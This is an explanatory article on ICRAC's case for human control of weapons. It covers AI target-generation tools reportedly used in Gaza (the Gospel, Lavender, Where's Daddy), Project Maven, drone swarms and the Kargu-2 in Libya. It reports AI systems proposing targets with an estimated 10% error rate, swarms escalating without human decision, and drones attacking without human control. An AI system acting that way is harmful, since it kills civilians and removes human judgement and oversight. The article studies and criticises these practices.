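# ICRAC on AI targeting systems, drone swarms and loitering munitions in current wars

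## ICRAC and its test for human control

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of academics, engineers, lawyers and campaigners who want international law to keep weapons under human control. It was founded in 2009, when many of the robots it worried about, which would find and attack targets on their own, were still prototypes. Its members have since applied the argument to software that draws up lists of targets for people to approve, drawing their cases from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Much of what they now say about such software had already been written by 2014.

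Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York and one of the founders, chairs ICRAC. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield and another founder, was chair before him and is now emeritus chair. The vice-chairs are Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund and Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London. ICRAC lists 38 members, officers included, and most work at universities. The group co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of civil society organisations that launched in April 2013 with a call for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Asaro, Schwarz and the lawyer Thompson Chengeta liaise between the two groups. When the UN Secretary-General collected views on military AI in 2025, ICRAC endorsed the campaign's submission in full and gave more detail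 on AI-enabled targeting in its own.

ICRAC's members do not always speak for ICRAC. At UN consultations on 13 May 2025, Asaro read out two statements in ICRAC's name. Matthew Bolton, who raised the question of help for victims, introduced himself as co-director of an institute at Pace University and a member of ICRAC. Working papers fall in between, since they carry ICRAC's label but individual members sign them. The newest statements on ICRAC's home page date from that day in May, so commentary on the fighting of 2026 comes mostly from members under their own names.

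### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects targets from sensor data and attacks them without further human intervention. One example is the American Phalanx naval gun, which detects an incoming missile and fires at it within seconds. ICRAC takes this definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate organization. The weapon need not contain any AI, and landmines also qualify under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC is concerned that the user sets only a general target profile, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed, and so cannot know in advance exactly what will trigger a strike, or when and where it will happen.

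A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions. For example, a program might go through phone records and drone footage and give an officer a list of buildings to consider bombing. No building is bombed until a person acts on the list. The Red Cross leaves such tools out of its paper on autonomous weapons, and whether a treaty should cover them is disputed.

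A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) describes the type that detects an enemy radar signal and bombs its source. Its makers assume that a radar signal means an anti-aircraft site, but the signal alone does not establish that the target is lawful. This type is also an autonomous weapon, whereas a similar drone is not if its operator watches the video and picks out a tank, even if the drone then locks on and steers itself for the last few seconds.

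In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another without an operator steering each one. A soldier might send up twenty to search a valley and let them divide the ground among themselves. These drones are not weapons if they only send back pictures, but they are autonomous weapons if each one picks and attacks its own target. ICRAC is concerned with who chooses the target, which the terms "loitering" and "swarm" do not specify because they describe how drones move and cooperate.

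### Six conditions

ICRAC set out its test in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. People who operate an AI-enabled autonomous weapon, or who decide to deploy one, should:

- have full awareness of the target area and its context at the time of a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes and surprises;
- take an active and deliberate part in the attack;
- have enough training, and enough understanding of the system and its likely behaviour;
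- have enough time;
- have the means and the knowledge to suspend the attack quickly.

ICRAC uses the term "meaningful human control" only for control that meets these conditions, as distinct from merely functional control, and holds that many autonomous weapons cannot meet them. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a parked truck using hour-old footage that does not show a bus that has since pulled up beside it. The strike would fail the test even though a person approved it, because the officer did not know the scene at the time of the attack and could not react to the change.

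The phrase "meaningful human control" came from outside ICRAC. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit Article 36, a British NGO, with bringing it to the centre of the debate from 2013. Richard Moyes of Article 36 is also a member of ICRAC. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from the premises that force applied by a machine without human control is widely thought unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without really understanding the situation, is not in control either. Governments liked the phrase partly because it was vague. ICRAC tries to specify what it means by setting conditions for human control.

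Five of the six conditions go back at least to 2014, when Sharkey and Brehm described what they then called "engaged" human control. ICRAC (2018) grouped these five into three in a statement that Schwarz read that August in Geneva to the governmental expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The statement also distinguished control in use, which covers what the operator must do during an attack, from control by design, which requires engineers to build a weapon that cannot work without such an operator. In ICRAC's view, neither good design nor legal review counts as human control in itself. The 2024 text added the sixth condition, training, though Amoroso and Tamburrini had already wanted a treaty section on it.

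It is less clear how strictly to read these conditions. Sharkey called his version necessary, but the August 2018 statement introduced them with the word "ideally". If every attack had to meet them, they would seem to rule out a good deal of ordinary warfare, such as artillery fire at map coordinates that nobody is watching.

### Automation bias and the five levels

The conditions about time and active participation rest on psychology. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) explained this psychology to diplomats by distinguishing fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning comes first, and it leads people to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous scene, invent a story to fit it, and overlook missing information. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks more widely and sees the wolf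 among his goats. Deliberate reasoning can correct such errors, but stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

In automation bias, the same weakness leads an operator to accept the target a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. Sharkey's main evidence is a study that M. L. Cummings published in 2006, using an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators whose role was to approve its choice were significantly less accurate. He also cites the US Army's Patriot missile systems in the Iraq war, whose operators had very little time to veto an attack. The systems shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The experiment is good evidence about what happens when the computer is wrong. But whether people do worse overall also depends on how often it is wrong and how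 well they would have done without it, which Sharkey does not discuss.

In 2024 ICRAC used the term more loosely, to mean a person's inability to keep up with a system that runs at superhuman speed. That is a separate problem, because an operator can distrust a machine and still have no time to check it. Training in scepticism would not help.

Sharkey's scale of control, which first appeared in the 2014 article with Brehm, runs from a person who chooses the target to a machine that attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini, both ICRAC members, later adapted it for a possible treaty. They thought a single rule for every weapon would be either too loose or too strict, so they made the levels with the most human control the default and let governments agree on exceptions.

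| Level | Who does what | Sharkey, 2018 | Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses | Could be acceptable, given real deliberation | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Exception, for targets mapped in advance or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
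| 4 | A program selects a target and a person can only veto | Unacceptable | Exception, for defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

A machine-made target list sits at level 2. Sharkey did not reject such lists outright, though this is easy to forget given how ICRAC writes about them now. He required the person to deliberate about whether each attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether any of the suggested targets is permissible. Sharkey and Brehm had also asked that the person pick the target whose attack would likely cause the least civilian harm. Ranked lists particularly worried Sharkey because a hurried operator will tend to take whatever is at the top.

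In practice, level 2 can be close to level 3. Choosing from a list implies leaving some targets out. If a unit means to strike everything on the list, and an officer works down it answering yes or no, the officer is judging one machine-chosen target at a time, which is level 3. ICRAC's later objections to target generation depend heavily on the claim that lists in current wars are too long and come too fast for anyone to do more than answer yes or no. The levels may not fit target lists exactly, because Sharkey adapted them from research on people supervising machinery and applied them to the decision that launches an attack. Several more people may handle a list of proposed targets before anyone fires.

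### Why a person has to do the weighing

The argument so far is practical: people check badly when they are rushed, so they need time. ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro delivered on 13 May 2025, makes an argument with a different basis. If it works, it would still hold for a machine that hardly ever missed.

Asaro's argument concerns proportionality, the rule of war that prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage. He argued that applying the rule requires someone to weigh a target's value to a military operation against a power station's value to a town, or the value of the lives of people nearby. These values are not inherently numerical. A programmer who assigns numbers to them does so arbitrarily, and one who trains an algorithm to learn them from data has given up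 responsibility for them altogether. In Asaro's view, only a moral agent, who understands such values from having lived a human life, can make the judgement. He therefore concluded that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

Asaro saw a further wrong in weapons designed to target people. Someone who attacks a tank accepts that the crew may die, but aims to remove the threat. A weapon built to find people is meant to kill them, and its designer authorises those killings before there is a particular person to assess as a target.

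A critic who cares mainly about outcomes will reject that last "by definition" and ask how many civilians die under each arrangement. ICRAC replies that precision is not the same as justified killing. A second difficulty matters more for target lists. Asaro's principle applies to machines that decide, so it does not rule out software that proposes a building, as long as an officer really weighs whether to strike it. To argue against decision-support systems, ICRAC also needs the practical claim that the officer has neither the time nor the knowledge to do this, which depends on how particular armies work.

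### Ban some, regulate the rest

In 2014 Sharkey and Brehm wanted a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons. By May 2024 ICRAC had endorsed the two-tier approach of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) gives a short, current version of that approach. The first tier would ban weapons that are too unpredictable to use lawfully and those that target people directly. The second would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC also wants these weapons kept away from civilians and supervised by someone who can step in and switch them off.

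The limit on targets is based on a legal distinction. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, wherever it is, while a bridge or a school becomes one only when fighters use it in certain ways, and may stop being one an hour later. A sensor profile can identify a warship but is poorly suited to determining how a school is being used. ICRAC therefore holds that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, and that anything civilian or dual-use always needs human judgement. This is somewhat firmer than the position of the ICRC (2022), which gives that restriction as one example of a limit on targets. ICRAC would also ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot use with meaningful human control.

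The two-tier proposal fits poorly with ICRAC's earlier position. In April 2018 Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC (2018), told the expert group that a weapon under meaningful human control is no longer an autonomous weapon. His scale ruled out anything with less human control than level 2. The two-tier proposal would let a ship's gun fire at missiles on its own while a sailor supervises, which is level 4 at best. The exceptions in Amoroso and Tamburrini's paper are probably the best way to reconcile the two positions. If the gun can hit only missiles and no civilians are nearby, people have made most of the necessary judgments before they switch it on.

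ICRAC and the Red Cross have also sought negotiations in different forums. ICRAC wants them held in the UN General Assembly because it fears that a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would leave out human rights and perhaps nuclear weapons. The Red Cross urged governments to launch talks on such a protocol at the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

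## The case against AI-generated target lists

Unlike the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, ICRAC's criticism of the war in Gaza concerns decision-support systems, which only propose people and buildings to bomb.

ICRAC took up AI targeting gradually. Its May 2024 submission on autonomous weapons covered the subject in a couple of sentences. ICRAC wanted "greater clarity" about what meaningful human control means when software generates and identifies targets, and wanted a treaty to cover systems that "generate or select targets". In April 2025, when the UN asked for views on military AI in general, ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) dealt almost entirely with AI-enabled targeting. A month later, in ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro told diplomats that some systems generate target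 lists faster than people can check whether the targets are lawful. He was speaking about autonomous weapons, and cited the lists as a sign that the weapons' promised precision is an illusion.

### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Asaro named no army, but the best-known lists of this kind are Israel's. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the Palestinian-Israeli magazine +972, above all from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch compared the press reports with what Israeli officers had themselves said and published.

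The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes places to bomb. According to the NZ Herald, it runs hundreds of predictive algorithms over intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and outputs the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. For example, it can detect tiny changes in years of satellite footage of a field, which may mean that Hamas has buried a rocket launcher there. A former military leader who worked on the systems said that they cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. The press reports that Human Rights Watch cites also mention the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army hits so that shocked residents will put pressure on Hamas. GRIP (2025), a Brussels research institute, puts the Gospel's output at up to 100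 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. Human Rights Watch thinks it relies on positive unlabelled learning, in which the software starts with people whom Israeli intelligence already suspects, finds what their data have in common, and looks for the same features in everybody else. Nobody in such training data is labelled "civilian". A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, suggests that the features might include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. Abraham's sources said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds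 on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man.

Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of those people arrives at a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm further technical details. It also warned that phone location is imprecise and that people in a war change phones. An alert could therefore be about the wrong person, such as a brother who has borrowed the phone.

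None of the three is an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each attack separately.

Israel disputes much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify members of armed groups or predict who belongs to one. It described the tool the newspaper had asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine every target independently, and that the army assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one.

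The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a presentation an Israeli officer gave a year earlier, in February 2023. The officer, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", in use in Gaza since 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The evidence for the 20 seconds is weaker. It comes from anonymous officers, Fortune (2024) could not verify their account, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. But the IDF's statement does not refute the officers' account, because it describes what the directives require, and soldiers under pressure may do something else.

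### Twenty seconds a name

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour day. At an hour each, which is not long for reading an intelligence file, 50 people working eight-hour days would need three months without a day off.

Abraham's sources also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Kozlovski (2024) calculates in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* that, if that rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This calculation is illustrative and does not show how many people on the list the army attacked.

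The 10% error rate is uncertain. According to The Conversation's *Gaza war*, it comes from a manual check of several hundred of Lavender's targets in the first weeks of the war. With a sample of 300, chance alone would put the true rate anywhere between roughly 7% and 13%, or between 2,500 and 5,000 people. The result also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, and the army has not published its criteria. The quick look that officers reportedly took would have missed most of these mistakes, because confirming that a target is male can catch a woman listed by error but not a male civilian.

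### ICRAC's five concerns

ICRAC's April 2025 submission starts with the training data. Before software can learn to find members of a group, someone has to label people as members, and ICRAC objects that labels such as "operative" and "affiliate" have no clear boundary. One of Abraham's sources wondered whether "operative" covers a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left years ago. Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers. An officer who sees only a name and a high score cannot tell what definition the score is based on, so when he approves the target he has not judged whether the man is a fighter. The rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, requires that judgement. When a human analyst uses a vague category, the officer can at least ask him what he meant.

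ICRAC, citing Human Rights Watch, next objects that the Israeli tools depend on constant surveillance of everyone in Gaza, including data from before the war, and that this violates human rights law. The objection is mainly to how Israel got the data, so it would stand even if an officer spent a whole day on each name. Its link to human control is indirect, and ICRAC does not explain it. Surveillance on this scale produces far more material than anyone can read, so reviewers probably check the software's result without reading the evidence behind it.

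Generating target lists with AI also changes what counts as a reason to attack someone. ICRAC distinguishes people whom soldiers can see posing an imminent threat from people whom software "discovers" because they resemble a profile. It calls targeting the second group guilt by association. An officer who reads that a man scores 85 knows only that he resembles the profile, and has no observed act to check, such as setting up a mortar.

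Israel has a reasonable legal answer to part of this. The IDF says membership of Hamas's military wing is enough to make a person a lawful target, so the army need not wait until he picks up a weapon. It has to identify members from some kind of indirect evidence, and ICRAC seems to want more than the rule demands. ICRAC's argument about doubt is stronger. Stop Killer Robots notes in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that an army must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. A score measures doubt, so officers who lower the threshold to get more targets are choosing to ignore more doubt.

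ICRAC's fourth concern is that software trained on past data may fail in a war, where circumstances change quickly. Repeatedly changing address might have been unusual in Gaza in 2022. In October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in the north, more than a million people, to leave, and a feature that once picked out a few suspects would then have matched much of the population. It is not publicly known whether the army adjusted Lavender for this.

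Estimates of civilian harm have a similar problem. Abraham's sources said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. The main flaw in this method is that families tend to leave together. If ten people lived in a house and 80% of the neighbourhood has gone, the software estimates that two people are inside, when there are probably either ten or none. An officer who relies on that number lacks the knowledge of the scene at the time of the attack that ICRAC's conditions for human control require. Kozlovski instead criticises the method for producing fractions, since half a person cannot exist, but fractions are normal in any estimate.

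The submission's last objections, to speed and scale, are the ones ICRAC relies on most. It argues that producing more targets faster undermines checking, greatly increases the potential harm to civilians and leaves less room to calm a conflict by other means. Human judgement, it says, then becomes "impossible or, de facto, meaningless". ICRAC also doubts that faster targeting wins wars, and thinks the supposed need for it feeds an arms race.

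An army could generate a thousand targets in a minute and spend a year reviewing them, so fast software does not by itself make judgement impossible. ICRAC's argument also depends on the army wanting to strike targets about as fast as they appear. Abraham's sources provide some evidence of this in Gaza. One recalled constant pressure for more targets from superiors who "really shouted at us".

ICRAC's conclusion is more cautious than its list of concerns. ICRAC writes that insofar as AI-enabled targeting "is shown to be contrary to international law", "the mandate must ...". This could rule out only uses that are already illegal, or it could mean that proof of illegal use would count against AI in targeting altogether. ICRAC does not say who has to supply the proof, which is a problem when armies keep their systems secret.

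Writing for Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* to halt the use of AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules are in place. ICRAC's own text does not call for a halt, although Moyes is a member. The UN discussed military AI in general again in June 2026, at informal exchanges in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), again cites Gaza.

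### Whether anyone can test such systems

In May 2025 Asaro also argued that the tools for verifying and validating AI systems do not yet exist, "if they are possible at all". Good, current data are hard to get in a war zone. The systems also need frequent updates, and any large update can break something that used to work, so testing has to start again. Viveros Álvarez argues in a 2024 article cited by ICRAC that if a system keeps learning from new data, its success rate keeps changing, so a published figure like Lavender's 90% may already be out of date.

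Asaro's claim about testing is too sweeping for target lists. If the reports are right, the IDF did test Lavender, crudely, by having people check a few hundred of its results. But an army cannot easily get an independent record of who is a fighter, so the checkers had to rely on Israeli intelligence, as the software did.

He also warned that generative AI invents false output that is hard to tell from the truth. That warning may apply to tools newer than Lavender, which the reports describe as a scoring system that does not generate text. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) cites reporting that Unit 8200 has developed a language model, trained on Palestinians' intercepted conversations, which analysts can question about particular people. It would be dangerous if the model made up an answer about someone's contacts.

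### How restraint wears down

Elke Schwarz, one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, was writing about these tools before ICRAC took them up. In December 2023, she and Neil Renic, who studies military technology at the University of Copenhagen, responded to the first reports about the Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. Human approval of the targets does little to reassure them, because they think such systems serve to expand the set of targets, not to refine it. One of Abraham's sources said that the Gospel allowed the army to find and attack the homes of fairly junior operatives. An army with only 50 new targets a year would presumably have chosen more important people.

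To explain why the people involved go along with this, Renic and Schwarz turn to Herbert Kelman, who wrote in 1973 about how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Kelman described three processes:

- In authorisation, people take part in an action without really making a decision, because they defer to someone above them. Abraham's sources reported something close to this when they said that they had, in effect, to treat Lavender's verdict as an order.
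- Routinisation turns killing into a series of small tasks. Moral questions then have fewer occasions to come up, and people attend to the details of the job instead of its meaning.
- Dehumanisation deprives the victims of their standing as people, and it can degrade the perpetrators too. One source who had used Lavender said that the army treated mistakes "statistically".

Schwarz's 2024 article *Gaza war* gives an American example of routine approval. Bloomberg had reported that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's target recommendation system, could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, against 30 without it, which is 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. An officer learning the system described the work as "Accept. Accept, Accept". Schwarz also infers that one of Lavender's key equations was "male equals militant", which goes beyond the evidence. According to the reports,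 officers checked that a target was male after Lavender had marked him, but the reports do not show that being male was enough for a high score.

Kelman's theory does not depend on AI, since a target folder compiled by human analysts and signed by a general could authorise and routinise killing just as well. Renic and Schwarz accept that hostility after the Hamas attacks of 7 October mattered a great deal in Gaza, but they argue that a more restrained army would still have some of the same trouble because the tools are meant for speed and scale. This cannot really be tested in Gaza, because there is no similar war without the software to compare it with. GRIP thinks the destruction might have been the same without AI.

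The claim that the tools expanded targeting has better support. Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, considers it clear from the available information that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. He has not seen the systems from the inside either.

### Accuracy about what?

Before the war in Gaza, Lucy Suchman, another vice-chair, had questioned what accuracy means in this setting. Her 2020 article *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* examined American claims of precision in targeted killings and the plans to automate more of that work through Project Maven. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme in Utrecht, summarises its argument that better technology cannot solve the problem of identifying targets by loose criteria. A missile can hit the intended house and still kill someone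 who should not have been on the target list.

In *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, Suchman contends that in Gaza the purpose of such systems shifted from precision to faster destruction. Once Israel treated the whole surface of Gaza as cover for Hamas tunnels, it needed an unbroken stream of targets, and the Gospel provided one. She cites the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said that the emphasis in the bombing was on damage and not on accuracy. Because Hagari was describing the bombing in general, his remark is good evidence of what commanders wanted but little evidence of how anyone had set up the software.

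Atay Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, imagines a future Lavender that is right 100% of the time, and doubts that even this would settle the matter. Software cannot observe membership of Hamas directly, so it has to rely on proxies such as contacts and movements. People define what counts as membership, so perfect accuracy would mean perfect agreement with their definition. Kozlovski even says that Lavender creates the truth it is meant to find. That claim seems wrong for a Hamas battalion commander, who is a fighter on any definition, but plausible for a man who helps the group unpaid.

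Kozlovski also tests Lavender against criteria from Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to be able to stop an unlawful attack, to answer for it and to exercise moral judgement. A system that only recommends targets meets all three on paper, but he argues that the reported practice met none, because reviewers had no time to object and could not see why the software had chosen someone. He worries that nobody may be morally responsible for the mistakes, but his own account suggests that officers could be. If they waived the checks knowing that one name in ten was wrong, they can be blamed even if nobody understood the algorithm.

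Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, is more concerned with how the errors arise. In her hypothetical examples, software might treat all ambulances as military after fighters misuse one, or link a man to an enemy commander because they went to the same school. She wants human judgement to be a firm requirement throughout any operation, and legal reviews of targeting software to be as strict as those for the weapons it supports.

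She also thinks AI in targeting decisions could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons, especially in cities. Kozlovski suspects the same and suggests the campaign to stop killer robots may have misjudged which kind of AI was the more immediate threat.

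## Swarms and loitering munitions

Years before ICRAC wrote about target lists, two of its members warned that weapons that choose their own targets could start a war nobody had decided on. This risk exists even if the software picks only lawful targets. For example, two groups of drones could start fighting by accident over open sea, far from any civilians.

### How two swarms could start a war

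ICRAC set out the scenario in its May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Two opposing swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, are flying fairly close together in international airspace. From there the argument has four steps:

1. If one swarm attacks, waiting even a few seconds could cost the other side its drones, so there is no time for a person to decide.
2. Both sides therefore program their swarms' reactions in advance, and both have a strong reason to include a fast counterattack.
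3. Neither side can test beforehand how its program will interact with the enemy's.
4. A false sign of attack, or a simple computer error, can then set off one swarm. The other responds, and the fighting grows before anyone can stop it.

The scenario goes back to Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, and Frank Sauer, an ICRAC member who studies international relations at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They sketched it in *Speed kills!*, a blog post published just before a UN meeting in 2016, and developed it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). In their example of a false sign, the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. During the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds set off an early-warning system in a similar way. People had time to check such warnings because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive,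 but they would have only seconds if two swarms were close to each other.

Altmann and Sauer also point to civilian programs that have reacted to each other in ways nobody intended. In April 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon sellers pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. This can happen even if neither program is faulty. If one seller always charges 25% more than the other, and the other always slightly undercuts the first, the price rises by nearly 25% every round. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive down American share prices sharply until circuit breakers suspended it, but nobody has the authority to suspend a fight between two air forces.

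These cases are good evidence that runaway reactions are possible, but ICRAC's claim that fast escalation is "possible and likely" is harder to support. Trading programs interact all day, whereas hostile swarms might rarely come close to each other, and governments could agree to keep them apart. Altmann and Sauer considered such an agreement but doubted that the leading powers would accept the loss of military capability.

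They expect swarm drones to be cheap and disposable, which makes a surprise attack more tempting but also gives a commander with plenty of drones less reason to shoot first just to save them. The pressure to counterattack would be stronger if the swarm were guarding something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier.

The risks would be greater where nuclear weapons are involved. Altmann and Sauer fear that swarms could threaten missile launchers and command systems, and that the possibility alone would make nuclear powers more nervous. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* adds that loitering weapons might reveal the positions of mobile missiles and submarines, which states count on to survive a first strike.

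Altmann and Sauer point out that the chain reaction needs autonomous weapons on both sides. The best-known reports from the wars in Libya and Ukraine concern drones attacking soldiers and vehicles, so these wars have provided little evidence about the chain reaction so far.

### One operator and twenty drones

Swarms raise another problem, even if only one side has them, because an operator may not have enough time to consider each target. ICRAC's conditions for human control require someone to take a deliberate part in an attack, with enough time and knowledge of the scene. According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, the Turkish company STM says that 20 of its Kargu drones can work together. If all 20 found targets at once and a single operator considered each for a minute, the last drone would wait 19 minutes. By then, its battery might be low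 and civilians might have walked into view. If the operator instead approved all 20 attacks within a minute, they would have an average of three seconds to consider each target.

Adding operators or limiting how many drones may attack at once would help with operator overload. Neither would prevent an accidental battle between two swarms, which would end before even several operators could act. Keeping hostile swarms far apart might prevent that battle, but it would not reduce a lone operator's workload.

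### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A loitering munition waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes. It is hard to classify because an operator can often either steer the same drone to a truck seen on video or let it look for a truck by itself. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference may be little more than a checkbox on a screen, and that the weapon can look identical from the outside in either mode.

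The best-known example is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target. In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, attacked Khalifa Haftar's troops near Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved and wrote that these "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

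The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had attacked while out of contact with its operator, or that one had killed anybody, but some newspapers concluded that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. The panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so it is unclear which hit what. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that this makes it hard to blame the casualties on any one weapon.

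Even if the drone attacked without a data link, a person could have chosen the target before the link was lost. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone could find a target itself, but does not show that it did.

The Turkish denials leave the same gap. STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir also denied that the drone attacks autonomously, but said Turkey could field that capability. STM had advertised the drone as having onboard learning algorithms that respond to vehicles and people.

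There is similar uncertainty about Russia's KUB-BLA. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* that one crashed in Kyiv in March 2022 without exploding. Experts identified the model from photographs. Its maker claims that it can recognise targets using AI, but CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* stresses that outside observers could not tell whether the Russians had used it that way.

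Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box", a secure record of the data that pass between a weapon and its operator. If other governments suspected an illegal attack, they could ask to see the record. The glass box would work better for a drone that returns to base than for one that blows itself up. The operator's equipment could still record which mode the drone was in at launch, but if the link then failed, any later data would be stored only on the drone and might not survive.

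ICRAC's Elke Schwarz told The Verge at the time that people should set aside the "slippery and political" debates about definitions and ask what such systems do. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, also thought the press had asked the wrong question, but ICRAC would reject his argument in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that a commander can obey the law without approving each strike, by sending the drone only where no civilians are likely to be.

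Nasu admitted that software may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. That is a serious problem for a weapon used against retreating troops. ICRAC objects more broadly and would ban autonomous weapons that target people, even where no civilians are present.

### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

In Ukraine, much of the push for autonomy comes from jamming. Both armies jam the radio links between enemy drones and their pilots, and a drone that loses its pilot just short of the target is likely to miss. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones with machine vision can keep homing in after the link fails, but they still relied on people to tell targets apart. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. In Euromaidan Press'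 *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" described the state of the art as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target and steering the final approach.

The military case for this kind of guidance is strong. When a pilot picks out a tank, the software only carries out the pilot's decision, so even ICRAC would not call the drone an autonomous weapon.

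A drone that locks onto a target chosen by an operator may still fall short of ICRAC's conditions for human control, which include being able to suspend an attack quickly. At 70 km/h, the drone covers the last 500 metres in about 26 seconds, and without a link nobody can call it off if an ambulance stops beside the target. But a gun crew cannot call back a shell either, so the loss of control over such a short distance seems small. Over ten kilometres, the same drone would fly for more than eight minutes, and the decision to attack might no longer be right by the time it arrived. The software can also switch its lock from a tank to a passing tractor that nobody chose as a target.

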